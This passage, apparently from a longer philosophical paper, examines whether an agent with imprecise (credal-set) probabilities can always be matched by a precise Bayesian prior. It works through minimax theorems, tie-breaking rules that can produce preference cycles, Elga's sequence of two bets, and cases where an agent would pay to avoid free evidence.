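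Statisticians call this prior least favorable, because it is the function in the set by which the agent's best available option is worth least. By any other function in the set, the worst-case choice alone still guarantees at least V. Writing E(d, P) for the expected utility of option d by function P, we get the minimax theorem:

highest over d of [lowest over P of E(d, P)] = lowest over P of [highest over d of E(d, P)].

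The name comes from game theory and refers to minimizing the maximum loss. The left side is what the agent can guarantee by choosing before an adversary picks the function, and the right side is what it can get by choosing afterwards. If the agent can choose only f or g and can't mix them, the left side is $3 and the right side is $5, so the equation fails.

Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, give the standard minimax theorem for finitely many states and a counterexample with infinitely many. Someone secretly picks one of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the agent names one too. The agent loses $1 if the secret fraction is smaller than its own and wins $1 if it is larger. Even by choosing at random, the agent can't keep its worst-case expected loss below $1. But given any ordinary prior over the fractions, it can name one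 so small that it almost certainly wins, so no such prior forces an expected loss of $1.

### An optimal policy that the prior would not produce

In the coin example, the precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 is indifferent between f, g and every mixture of them. Nothing in its prior or utility function makes it randomize, so it could take f every time. To reproduce the worst-case agent's behavior, it needs its own tie-breaker that selects the even mixture.

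The same thing happens whenever the worst-case choice is a mixture of two or more acts. The expected value of a mixture is an average of the values of its components, so it can equal the highest available value only if every component does. Grünwald and Dawid prove more generally that any prior with an optimal randomized act also has an optimal act without randomization. A precise Bayesian therefore never has a positive reason to randomize. So the theorem shows only that some prior permits the agent's policy, not that the prior would lead anyone to adopt it.

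This is awkward for a critic who wants to remove the tie-breaker along with the credal set. The least favorable prior always produces an exact tie when the worst-case choice is a mixture, so the critic can't reply that exact ties are rare, even though they are for an arbitrary prior. That reply works better when the worst-case choice isn't a mixture. If the agent has the 60 percent report, for example, its best worst-case policy is to follow it, for an expected $6 in either state. Every P(H) from 0.4 to 0.6 is then least favorable, and a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5 strictly prefers to follow the report, so that prior produces the policy without a tie-breaker.

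### The prior can change with the menu and the task

Suppose f pays $15 if H, while g still pays $10 if not. The worst-case agent now takes f with probability 0.4, which has an expected value of $6 whatever the value of P(H). The least favorable prior is now P(H) = 0.4, where the two bets are tied again. A precise Bayesian who kept the 0.5 from the old menu would value f at $7.50 and g at $5, and would take f without randomizing. The matching prior changed because the payoffs did, even though nobody learned anything about the coin.

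Grünwald and Dawid define a generalized entropy for each decision problem, which is the lowest expected loss that any available act can achieve for a given distribution. Under broad conditions, the act that minimizes worst-case expected loss over a convex set of distributions is among the optimal acts for the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. Because this entropy depends on the problem's losses, a different problem generally requires a different distribution to represent the same set.

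The prior that reproduces an agent's choices can depend even on how much data the agent plans to collect. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) derives estimates of how common a gene variant is that minimize the worst-case expected loss. Under squared error, the estimate is optimal for a bell-shaped prior centered on one half, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to √(n/2), where n is the sample size. For a sample of 50, both parameters are 5 and the prior's standard deviation is about 0.15. For a sample of 200, they are 10 and it is about 0.11. This would be a very strange description of a geneticist's beliefs before collecting data, because the variant's frequency has nothing to do with how many people someone plans to test.

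In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) show that each later step of the worst-case policy is optimal under the least favorable prior conditionalized on the data, just as each later step of a Bayesian's policy is optimal under the Bayesian's own conditionalized prior. They contrast this with a Bayesian's prior, which is fixed before anyone specifies a problem and serves for all problems. The least favorable prior depends on the criterion and the available decision rules, need not be unique, and need not represent what the decision maker believes after seeing the data. The dependence on the problem is the main difficulty for the critic, because designers can compute the least favorable prior only after they know the credal set and the menu, and the theorem gives them no reason to expect that the prior for one menu will suit the next.

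## Single choices and sets of menus that no prior fits

The theorems that supply a matching prior assume that the agent can mix its options, and they supply a prior for only one menu at a time. If the agent can't mix, or if the same prior must fit several menus, the agent can make choices that no prior fits, even when it learns nothing and no time passes. Utility is still linear in dollars here, and the critic may use any prior, inside or outside the credal set.

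### A sure $4

Suppose the agent can take f, which pays $10 if H, or g, which pays $10 if not H, or a new option h, which pays $4 for sure. The agent gets no report about the coin and can't mix the options.

| Option | P(H) = 0.3 | P(H) = 0.5 | P(H) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f: $10 if H | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| g: $10 if not H | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| h: $4 for sure | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each bet is worth less than $4 at one end of the interval and more at the other, so neither beats h in the unanimity ranking, and h is maximal. It also has the best worst case, $4 against $3 for either bet, so an agent that follows the best-worst-case rule takes it. A precise Bayesian would never take h, because at every prior at least one bet is worth $5 or more. That bet is f if P(H) is at least 0.5, and g if P(H) is at most 0.5.

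*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) uses nearly the same three options to separate maximality from E-admissibility. Troffaes has an example with a much smaller margin, in which one option pays 2.35 for sure and has the best worst case, but at every prior some other option is worth at least 2.40.

The wider the interval, the wider the range of sums for which this happens. If h paid less than $3, both bets would beat it according to every function in the credal set. If it paid $5 or more, it would be optimal for a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5. For any sum between $3 and $5, the best-worst-case agent takes the money, which no precise Bayesian would do. With an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, that range shrinks to between $4 and $5, and with the single value 0.5 it disappears.

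The example depends on letting the agent take any maximal option. Levi's theory is stricter. As Schervish and colleagues describe it, the agent first discards every option that isn't E-admissible, and only then considers matters such as security. Levi's agent would therefore discard h and choose between f and g, and the critic has a prior that fits either choice.

The example also fails if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between f and g. The toss is worth $5 at every value of P(H), which is $1 more than h, so h is no longer maximal. Walley's theorem implies that if an option is optimal under no function in the credal set, some mixture of options has a higher expected payoff under every function in the set. In Troffaes's example, the agent can take an option that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails with probability 0.8, and otherwise one that pays 4 on tails only. This mixture has an expected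 payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Almost any agent can find a coin to toss, so choosing the sure $4 is weak evidence against the critic. It matters mainly for an agent that can't bind itself to the coin's result and takes the $4 after all, like the people in the urn example who go back to betting on white. A critic who may also change the utility function can explain the choice another way, for example by making $4 worth more than half as much as $10.

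### A complete ranking with no prior behind it

Mixing doesn't help the critic when two menus require different priors. An agent that values options by their worst case will price a ticket that pays $1 if H at $0.30, because P(H) may be as low as 0.3. It will also price a ticket that pays $1 if not H at $0.30, because P(H) may be as high as 0.7. These prices add up to $0.60, but a precise Bayesian's must add up to $1, because they equal its probabilities for H and not H.

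The same difficulty arose with the agent that refused both offers for the $100 ticket, and mixtures don't remove it. When the worst-case agent chooses between the $1 ticket on H and a sure $0.40, it takes the $0.40, and it does the same when the ticket is on not-H. Adding mixtures to either menu changes nothing, because any chance of getting the ticket instead of the money lowers the worst-case expected payoff. Within the credal set, the priors that fit the first choice give H a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and those that fit the second give it a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, so no prior fits both.

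This agent gives every option a single number, so its ranking of the options is complete and transitive.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) derives this ranking as a cautious way to complete the unanimity ranking. It describes a decision maker with two rankings. The first is a unanimity ranking and contains only preferences that she can convince others are right. The second contains preferences that others can't convince her are wrong, and it is complete because she has to decide in the end.

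Two axioms, consistency and caution, connect the rankings. Consistency requires the second ranking to place one option at least as high as another whenever the first does. Caution is slightly weaker than default to certainty because it lets the sure option tie with the uncertain one instead of requiring it to rank strictly higher. Either caution or default to certainty leads to the worst-case ranking, given consistency and suitable background axioms.

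When default to certainty is assumed, the ticket on H can illustrate the main step of the proof. Continuity and the other axioms ensure that the second ranking ranks some sure amount exactly equal to the ticket. Suppose that amount is $0.35. The ticket is worth only $0.30 by the function with P(H) = 0.3, so the unanimity ranking doesn't place it at least as high as $0.35. Default to certainty then puts the $0.35 strictly above the ticket, so the two can't be equal. Suppose instead that the amount is $0.25. The ticket is worth at least $0.30 by every function, so consistency places it at least as high as a sure $0.30, which is better than $0.25. Again the two can't be equal. The same reasoning rules out every amount except $0.30.

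The completed ranking violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, one option ranks at least as high as another exactly when it still does after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. The worst-case agent ranks the two tickets equally, but ranks them differently once each is mixed half and half with the ticket on H. The ticket on H, mixed with itself, is still worth $0.30 in the worst case, while the ticket on not-H becomes a coin toss between the two tickets, which is worth $0.50 at every value of P(H).

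Gilboa and colleagues argue that a reasonable person need not be embarrassed by this. She called the tickets equal only because she had no information to separate them, and only one of the mixtures removes her uncertainty. They keep full independence for the unanimity ranking, but for the completed ranking they require it only when the third option is a sure one. *Objective rationality* (2016) retraces their theorem and shows that the preference for such hedges follows from consistency and caution, given the background axioms.

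If the completed ranking must also satisfy full independence, the critic is right. In a longer working-paper version with the same title, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) point out that any completion satisfying consistency and the usual expected utility axioms amounts to selecting one prior from the credal set. So for agents with a complete and well-behaved ranking, the disagreement is about whether to accept independence.

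Caution is also open to criticism, and Gilboa and colleagues themselves call it rather extreme. Suppose someone with no information is offered a bet that gains 1 in every state except one, where it loses a tiny amount. Caution requires them to refuse. A less cautious agent could apply the worst-case rule to only part of its credal set, for example from 0.4 to 0.6. It would then price each ticket at $0.40. These prices add up to $0.80, so no prior would fit them either.

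### A cycle from the least-side-effects rule

Some tie-breakers don't produce a ranking. Let A be a bet that wins $6 if H and loses $4 otherwise, let A+ be the same bet with $0.50 added either way, and let B pay $0 for sure. A might be letting a standing order go through. B might be canceling it, which inconveniences a few people, and A+ might be rerouting it through a cheaper supplier, which saves $0.50 but inconveniences many more. A then has the fewest side effects, followed by B and then A+.

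The expected value of A ranges from −$1 to +$3 and that of A+ from −$0.50 to +$3.50. The unanimity ranking puts A+ above A and leaves B unranked against both. An agent that breaks ties by least side effects therefore chooses A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. No prior fits these choices, and neither does any other ranking of the three options, because A would have to rank above B, B above A+, and A+ above A, which is impossible.

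If all three options are on the menu, A+ eliminates A, and the agent then chooses B over A+ because B has milder side effects. If someone withdraws A+, which the agent wasn't going to take, the agent switches from B to A. *A Simple Model of Two-Stage Choice* (Horan 2016) studies such agents, which first discard whatever one transitive ranking rules out and then choose by a second one. An agent maximizes a single strict ranking exactly when removing an option it didn't choose never changes its choice, and two-stage agents can violate this condition. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti 2005) proposes a more general two-stage model, which allows for the cyclic choices that people make in experiments.

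### When the choices do fit a ranking

Not every side-effects rule leads to a cycle, and an exact condition determines which ones do. Take a finite set of options and a strict tie-breaking order, which ranks every pair without ties. The agent uses this order only to choose among maximal options. Say that x wins against y if the unanimity ranking puts x above y, or if it leaves the two unranked and the tie-breaking order puts x above y. The winner is the option the agent picks from a menu of just x and y.

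Some strict ranking puts the agent's choice at the top of every menu if and only if the relation "wins against" contains no cycle.

If such a ranking exists, the wins can't form a cycle. Whenever x wins against y, the agent picks x from the menu of those two, so the ranking has x above y. A cycle of wins would therefore rank an option above itself, which is impossible.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Every pair of options has exactly one winner, so if x wins against y and y wins against z, then x wins against z, because a win for z would complete a cycle. The relation is therefore a strict ranking. On any menu, let x be the option that wins against all the others. Nothing on the menu beats x in the unanimity ranking, so x is maximal. If y is also maximal, neither beats the other in the unanimity ranking, so x must win because the tie-breaking order puts it above y. The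 agent therefore picks x, the highest-ranked option on the menu.

To rule out cycles, a designer only has to check groups of three options. In a longer cycle, each option beats the next. If the third option also beats the first, the first three form a cycle, and if the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle to which the same argument applies. In a cycle of three, neither the unanimity ranking nor the tie-breaking order can supply all the wins, since both are transitive. The unanimity ranking can't supply two either, because it would then rank the third pair the opposite way. So it must supply one and the tie-breaking order two, as in the example, where the unanimity ranking puts A+ above A and the tie-breaking order puts A above B and B above A+.

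This is closely related to a theorem of the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Bradley (2015) explains in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that an incomplete preference relation has a complete and transitive extension exactly when none of its cycles contains a strict preference.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to use a tie-breaking order that never contradicts the unanimity ranking. In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) model a person who consults an adviser about hard choices. They similarly require the adviser's ranking to agree with what the person is already sure of, since it would be odd to trust an adviser who disagreed. But the condition here doesn't require full agreement. If B had more side effects than A+, the side-effects order would still contradict the unanimity ranking on A and A+, but the agent's choices would fit the ranking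 A+, A, B.

Even when the condition holds, the agent's choices only have to fit a ranking, and the example of the two $0.30 tickets shows that no prior fits some rankings.

### Which tie-breakers are at risk

The midpoint and best-worst-case rules can't produce these cycles, because both score one option above another whenever every function in the credal set gives the first a higher expected utility. Safety criteria that ignore payoff, such as an action's side effects, how easily people can reverse it, or how many people it affects, have no such connection to expected utility. They can therefore rank A above B and B above A+.

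But the criterion alone doesn't create the cycle. A precise Bayesian who breaks exact ties by least side effects never cycles, because an option that is better than one of two tied options is also better than the other. With P(H) = 0.4, for example, A and B are both worth $0, so this agent takes A for its smaller side effects. A+ is worth $0.50, so the agent prefers it to both. The cycle arises only if the functions in the set disagree about whether A+ is better than B. In this example, they all rank A+ above B once the sweetener exceeds $1.

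Default rules can run into the same trouble because they need a second rule for cases where the default is ruled out. Suppose an agent declines whenever it is undecided, and uses the midpoint rule when declining is ruled out. If it is offered only A, it declines. If it is offered a choice between A and a sure $0.50, declining is ruled out because the $0.50 is better according to every function. The midpoint rule then favors A, which is worth $1 at P(H) = 0.5, so the agent takes the gamble it declined when A was offered alone. If its second rule were the best-worst-case rule, it would take the $0.50.

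### Cycles as a defect

A critic can grant all this and reply that cyclic choices are a defect. Being impossible for a precise Bayesian to imitate does not make an agent safer, and engineers would want to remove the cycle as soon as they found it. Gilboa and colleagues believe that someone with cyclic strict preferences can be convinced that she is wrong. Even Bradley, who argues that rational preferences need not be complete or fully transitive, rules out cycles that contain a strict preference, partly because an agent with them can lose money through a series of trades.

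A defender might answer that the agent has only one preference among the three options, for A+ over A, and that its other two choices were made without a preference. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a decision maker who similarly protests that some of her choices were nearly arbitrary and that nobody should build theories on them. Her consultant replies that she is somewhat committed to them simply because she made them.

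The reply seems right about this agent, most clearly by the agent's own safety criterion. When all three options are on the menu, the agent chooses B, even though A has smaller side effects. It discards A because A+ pays 50 cents more, then rejects A+ because of its side effects. A designer who added the tie-breaker to keep side effects low would hardly want that result.

If the designer repairs the rule to remove all cycles, the agent's choices fit a single ranking. The critic still has to show that this ranking comes from a prior. The objection to cycles doesn't help show that, because the agent that prices both tickets at $0.30 has no cycles.

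## Sequences of bets that no single prior fits

So far the agent has faced single choices, or separate choices that it would never face together. When it expects a series of offers, it can make a sequence of choices within a single run of events that no precise Bayesian would make, and it can lose money by doing so.

### Two bets that guarantee $5

Elga's argument for exact probabilities uses two bets on H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bookmaker offers A, waits for an answer, then immediately offers B. The agent knows all this beforehand and knows it will learn nothing about H between the offers.

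| Bets taken | If H | If not H | Expected value at P(H) = 0.3 | Expected value at P(H) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| A only | −10 | +15 | +7.50 | −2.50 |
| B only | +15 | −10 | −2.50 | +7.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability of H, A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and B is worth 25p − 10. A Bayesian with a single prior therefore refuses A only if p is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if p is at most 0.4, so she never refuses both.

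An agent whose interval for H runs from 0.3 to 0.7 is undecided about bet A and then about bet B. If its default is to decline, it turns down both, and no single prior fits both refusals. Unlike the two refusals of the $100 ticket, which came from separate copies of the agent, these come from one agent within a minute. By declining both bets, the agent also gives up $5 that it would have gained whether or not H is true.

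Elga's premise is only that refusing both bets is irrational, not that a rational agent must take both, since someone nearly certain of H would rather have B alone. Elga admits to having no argument for this premise beyond asking readers to picture the case vividly. A narrower interval doesn't avoid the problem. If P(H) ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, the bookmaker could offer to sell the agent a $100 ticket on H for $49.50 and then to buy one for $50.50. The agent would be undecided about each offer, although the two together guarantee a $1 profit.

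Some defenders accept this result. Elga reports that Isaac Levi's theory permits refusing both bets, and that Levi embraced this, partly because forbidding it would make probability judgments too rigid over time. In a similar case, Levi denied that a rational agent must use the same distribution in two different hypothetical contexts. That seems right when the contexts exclude each other, as with the separate ticket offers, but it is harder to believe when the agent knows it will get two offers in succession. Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at favorable odds, and replied that cowards may be rational. If Levi and Seidenfeld are right, the critic can no longer rely on premise 2, but an agent who refuses both bets still ends up with $5 less than one who accepts both.

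### Looking ahead to the second bet

Elga originally thought that the best-worst-case rule could also lead an agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew this claim after Seidenfeld, and later Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that such an agent can foresee whether it will accept B.

If the agent has already taken A, adding B guarantees $5 in total, while A alone may be worth as little as −$2.50, so it takes B. If it has refused A, B alone may be worth as little as −$2.50, so it refuses B too. At the first offer the agent is therefore choosing between both bets and neither, and it takes A.

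Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that an agent following this rule takes at least one of the bets, whatever its interval. If the lowest probability for H is above 0.4, B is worth taking even in the worst case, so an agent that refuses A will take B. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a worst case of at most $0, whatever the agent does next. Taking A has a worst case of at least $5, because the agent can add B and will decline B only if A alone has a better worst case, so it takes A. The proof assumes that the agent remembers its first choice, knows its own beliefs, and is certain that it will keep to the rule.

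Chandler also points out that Elga's premise doesn't follow from the principle that nobody should choose a dominated option. Taking both bets dominates taking neither, but the agent decides on A and then on B, so it never chooses between those two packages.

Foresight doesn't help the agent that declines when undecided. Once it holds A, adding B would replace a gamble worth between −$2.50 and $7.50 with a sure $5. That is an improvement on some functions in its credal set but not on others, so the agent would decline B. Foreseeing this, it treats the first offer as a choice between A alone and nothing, and declines. Chandler shows that agents who may take any E-admissible or maximal option can also refuse both bets. If such an agent expects to make the same choice about B whether or not it takes A, B doesn't affect the first decision, and the agent remains undecided about A.

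The best-worst-case agent takes both bets, as would a precise Bayesian with P(H) = 0.5, so the critic can match its behavior in Elga's sequence. The match fails when the bookmaker offers only one of the bets, because the agent refuses either bet on its own. Even within the sequence, the agent plans to take B if it holds A and refuse B if it doesn't. But B is worth the same to a precise Bayesian with utility linear in dollars whether or not they already hold A. Only P(H) = 0.4 permits the whole plan, because B is then worth exactly 0, and the critic still needs a tie-breaker to take B in one case and refuse it in the other.

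Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, lists Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele among the philosophers who replied to Elga by appealing to the agent's foresight, though this wasn't their final objection. Mahtani rejects the reply because people with imprecise beliefs typically bet on a whim when their beliefs don't settle the matter, as they might when guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. They can't predict how they will respond to bet B, so they can't work backward from that response.

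This seems a fair description of most people, but not of an agent with a fixed tie-breaker. Mahtani allows that someone could settle every such case by an arbitrary but stable rule, as the agent in premise 1 does.

### Narrowing the credal set

Elga considers three further repairs. All three let the agent refuse B if the bookmaker offers only that bet, but not if the agent has already refused A.

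Under the narrowing proposal, an agent that acts discards every probability function that gives another option a higher expected value. Refusing A leaves only the functions with P(H) from 0.6 to 0.7. On all of these, B has an expected value of at least $5, so the agent takes it.

Elga objects that, under the narrowing proposal, the agent changes its opinion about H without learning anything relevant. Someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a rain poncho, or confident of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket. Mahtani adds the case of a bettor who buys two tickets, for $0.50 and $0.51, that each pay $1 if the same event occurs. Five minutes later the bookmaker returns, explains that the betting slips have blown away, and makes the same offers again. Under the narrowing proposal, the bettor may no longer refuse the cheaper ticket.

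The proposal is even less attractive for an agent that declines by default, because declining a single bet can remove most of the imprecision in its probabilities. Suppose it declines to pay $31 for a ticket that pays $100 if H. Buying had positive expected value on every function with P(H) above 0.31, so the agent discards those functions, and its interval shrinks to between 0.30 and 0.31. It will then sell such a ticket for $35, although it would previously have turned down $65.

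Narrowing also gives the critic most of what they want. As long as the agent keeps to E-admissible options, any function left in its set recommends everything it has done so far, so each history has a matching prior. Each choice that its beliefs didn't settle brings the agent closer to being a precise Bayesian. Its original credal set still matters in one respect, because the order of the offers decides which precise Bayesian it becomes. The agent ends up with P(H) at 0.6 or more if the bookmaker offers A first and at 0.4 or less if B comes first, and no prior chosen in advance produces both results.

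### Plans and whole sequences

The other two repairs leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. Under the planning proposal, an agent that refuses A forms a plan at the same time to take B, and then carries it out. Under the sequence proposal, the agent needs no plan, but standards of rationality apply to whole sequences of actions as well as to single ones. Refusing both bets is an irrational sequence. As Mahtani describes this test, a single function in the credal set must recommend every choice in the sequence.

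Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now offered B. In the other, she is offered only B. Her opinion about H is the same in both situations, and so are the consequences of taking or refusing B. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in the first situation while letting her refuse it in the second. Since Sally cares only about money, she doesn't dislike breaking plans, and without such a dislike, Elga finds a rule against breaking them no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Elga acknowledges that resolute choice theorists disagree, because people who keep to their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than those who don't.

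Sally's example is a stronger objection to a supposed requirement of rationality than to a tie-breaker. She is undecided about B in both situations, so something other than her beliefs and desires has to settle what she does. A tie-breaker that takes her earlier choices into account never makes her pick an option that her credal set ranks below another. *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* (Richard Bradley, 2022) describes a model by Huttegger and Rothfus in which a plan is dynamically consistent only if the agent is permitted to choose it at every point she reaches while carrying it out. The plan to refuse A and then take B meets this condition, because B is permitted when it is offered. Researchers have proposed similar planning rules for artificial agents.

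Suppose the agent declines whenever it is undecided, unless declining would leave no function in its credal set that fits all its choices so far. If the bookmaker offers only B, the agent declines, which requires P(H) to be at most 0.4. If the bookmaker offers A and then B, the agent declines A and takes B, which requires P(H) to be at least 0.6. Each history fits a prior within the agent's interval, such as 0.35 for the first and 0.65 for the second, but no prior fits both.

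This agent is the best example so far for a defender of imprecise probabilities. Its choices differ from those of every precise Bayesian, yet it doesn't pass up a sure gain in either history, because at least one of its probability functions ranks nothing above what it did. Replacing it with the prior 0.65 would give an agent that takes B when B is offered alone, and replacing it with 0.35 would give one that takes A when A is offered alone.

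Mahtani regards the planning and sequence proposals as the serious contenders, provided they apply only to some series of choices. Otherwise they would also prohibit the person whose betting slips blew away from answering differently the second time. Mahtani also thinks Elga's own position has an unwelcome consequence. If rational people always bet as a single prior would have them bet, then nearly everyone is irrational, in the ordinary sense in which refusing both bets would be stupid.

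### Stand-ins that the agent later drops

Sarah Moss's view, which Lennertz develops, allows more freedom, because an agent may identify with one precise probability now and a different one later without new evidence.

In Moss's example, your elderly mother must move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city. One day you conclude that she will probably be happiest with you, so you refuse to trade a friend five local bus tickets, which your mother would use, for 5,000 frequent flyer miles. The next morning, having learned nothing new, you lean toward your sister's home. You then refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets, because you expect to fly there often. Accepting both trades would have left you one ticket ahead, but Moss sees nothing irrational in changing your mind like this. But Moss agrees that refusing both of Elga's bets is typically irrational, because people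 can't usually change the probability they identify with so quickly and easily.

Seamus Bradley objects that Moss's rule, like those of Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, has trouble justifying a lasting aversion to unknown chances, and this aversion is one of the motivations for imprecise probabilities. Someone who always refuses to pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if H, and also for one that pays $100 if not-H, would have to keep switching the probability they identify with.

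Richard Bradley made a related proposal in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). An agent that has to decide can adopt a precise probability function as a stand-in for its credal set, then abandon the stand-in as it learns more. At any one decision, such an agent acts exactly as a precise Bayesian would, which seems to support the critic. But Katie Steele argues in *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* (2021) that it may not do so over time, because someone may be able to inflict a sure loss on it.

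Such a loss can arise if the agent always uses the midpoint of its current interval. Suppose it will soon get a report about H that has a 75% chance of being right, whichever way the coin lands. The agent's current midpoint for H is 0.5, so its probability for H given a report of "heads" is 0.75, as is its probability for not-H given a report of "tails". It therefore signs a contract to pay $74 for a ticket that pays $100 if the report is right, and expects to gain $1.

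Suppose the report is "heads". The agent drops its stand-in and conditionalizes every function in its credal set, which gives an interval for H from 0.5625 to 0.875. The new midpoint is about 0.72, so the agent values the ticket at about $72 and will sell it back for $73. If the report is "tails", the same thing happens with the ticket on not-H. The agent loses $1 either way. A precise Bayesian who starts at 0.5 would still value the ticket at $75 after the report and would refuse to sell it for $73.

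Steele suggests choosing the stand-in by geometric averaging instead, which means multiplying the odds of H at the two ends of the interval and taking the square root. The odds are 3/7 when P(H) = 0.3 and 7/3 when P(H) = 0.7, so their geometric average is 1, or a probability of 0.5. A report of "heads" triples the odds at both ends, to 9/7 and 7. The geometric average is now 3, or a probability of 0.75, which is what the agent would get by conditionalizing its old stand-in. The same is true of any report whose reliability the functions agree on, because the report multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

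Either way of choosing the stand-in leaves the defender with a problem. An agent that uses midpoints bets differently from every precise Bayesian, but a bookmaker can exploit the difference to guarantee it a loss. Using geometric averages removes the sure loss, but the agent then bets on H exactly like a precise Bayesian who starts at 0.5, so its designers could have given it that prior instead.

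### What an observer could establish

Elga stipulates that no news about H arrives between the two bets. An observer who sees only the bets may not know this, and hidden news can make a strange sequence of choices reasonable. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba 2025) gives the example of a chief executive who invests in a project and then pulls out. Whatever the state of the world, the executive would have done better never to invest, but may have received good news before investing and bad news afterward.

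De Oliveira and Lamba consider an observer who knows the agent's utility function but not its prior or what it learns. The observer can rationalize a sequence of actions if, for some prior and some flow of information, an expected utility maximizer would take that sequence with positive probability. Checking every possible flow of information directly would be impractical, so they look for a single piece of advice that would have made the agent better off regardless of what it knew.

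They call such advice a deviation rule. It specifies what the agent should do instead of each action it was about to take, and at every step it may depend only on what the agent has done or intended so far. A deviation rule dominates a sequence if it raises the payoff of that sequence in every state of the world and never lowers the payoff of any other sequence. Their main theorem is that an observer cannot rationalize a sequence if and only if some deviation rule dominates it. With only one choice, the theorem reduces to a version of Wald's result about dominated options.

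A single observed choice is sometimes enough to show that no prior fits. Suppose a firm must back one of two technologies, and earns 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait, but waiting multiplies its eventual payoff by a factor δ below 1. Choosing now by tossing a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, while waiting gives at most 5δ. If δ is below 0.8, tossing a coin whenever the firm would otherwise wait therefore dominates waiting, and no prior can explain why a firm waits, even if the firm has information that an observer can't see.

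No deviation rule dominates refusing both of Elga's bets, because evidence hidden from an observer could make both refusals rational. The agent's evidence may first have raised its probability for H to 0.6 and then lowered it to 0.4. The obvious rule is to take both bets, but it would have to begin with "whenever you are about to refuse A, take it", since nobody knows at that stage what the agent will do about B. Sometimes the agent would have refused A, taken B alone and won $15, and the rule would have reduced this to $5.

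Such reversals can't happen every time. A Bayesian's present probability for H must equal the average of the probabilities that it expects to have later. Suppose it refuses A with P(H) = 0.6, the lowest probability that allows this, and let x be the chance that news then lowers its probability to 0.4 or less. Its probability can't rise above 1 in the remaining cases, so

0.6 ≤ 0.4x + 1(1 − x),

which means that x is at most 2/3. The news reaches this limit if it lowers the probability to exactly 0.4 two times in three and otherwise makes the agent certain of H. Starting above 0.6 only lowers the limit, and so does sometimes taking A.

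A deviation rule under which the agent takes both bets whenever it was about to refuse A gives the same limit. The agent gains $5 each time it would have refused both, and loses at most $10 each time it would have taken only B. If it refuses both more than two-thirds of the time, the gains outweigh the losses whatever it knew. De Oliveira and Lamba also find a two-thirds limit on how often executives can invest and then pull out. Never investing would gain 1 each time an executive would have pulled out and lose at most 2 each time one would have carried on.

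An agent that declines by default refuses both bets every time. If a bookmaker offered it pairs like this on many unrelated propositions, then after enough trials an observer could conclude that no prior and no flow of news explains the refusals. The contradiction is easier to see if the observer also learns how each proposition turned out. For the refusals to make sense, H must have been true in at least 60 percent of the cases in which the agent refused A, and in at most 40 percent of those in which it refused both. Because the agent always refuses both, these are the same cases, and the two conditions cannot both hold.

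The agent that judges whole sequences is harder to distinguish from an agent with a single prior, because each of its two histories fits some prior on its own. An observer would have to compare cases in which the agent could take only B with cases in which it could take A and then B. The observer would also have to assign the offers at random, so that the critic couldn't explain the difference in choices by supposing that H was more likely in one group than in the other.

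All these tests assume the observer knows the agent's utility function. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that the more risk averse an agent is, the more sequences an observer can rationalize, so an observer unsure of the agent's attitude to risk can rule out less.

### Paying to avoid free information

Imprecise probabilities can also show in how an agent treats information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that has a single prior and maximizes expected utility never pays to avoid free evidence before making a decision, because it can always ignore the evidence. For each possible piece of evidence, the option that then looks best is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen without looking, so on average the agent expects to do at least as well by looking. In the earlier choice between f and g, for example, a report that was right 60 percent of the time raised the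 expected payoff from $5 to $6 for an agent with P(H) = 0.5.

*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) gives a case in which an agent with imprecise probabilities may pay to avoid evidence. A version of it works with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose Jack knows whether H is true and has a second coin that everyone knows is fair. If H is true, Jack paints "H" on the heads side and "not H" on the tails side. If H is false, he paints them the other way round. The paint hides which side is heads. Jack then tosses the fair coin, and the agent may look at the result before deciding whether to bet that it landed heads. The bet wins $100 or loses $90.

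Without looking, the agent gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, so the bet is worth $5. If it looks and sees "H", the coin landed heads if and only if H is true, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. If it sees "not H", the coin landed heads if and only if H is false, which gives the same interval. Either way, the bet is then worth anything from −$33 to +$43.

An agent that declines when undecided, or follows the best-worst-case rule, will turn the bet down if it looks. It can foresee this, so looking is worth $0 to it, while betting without looking is worth $5. It will therefore pay $4 not to look. Elga mentions as a drawback of the best-worst-case rule that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

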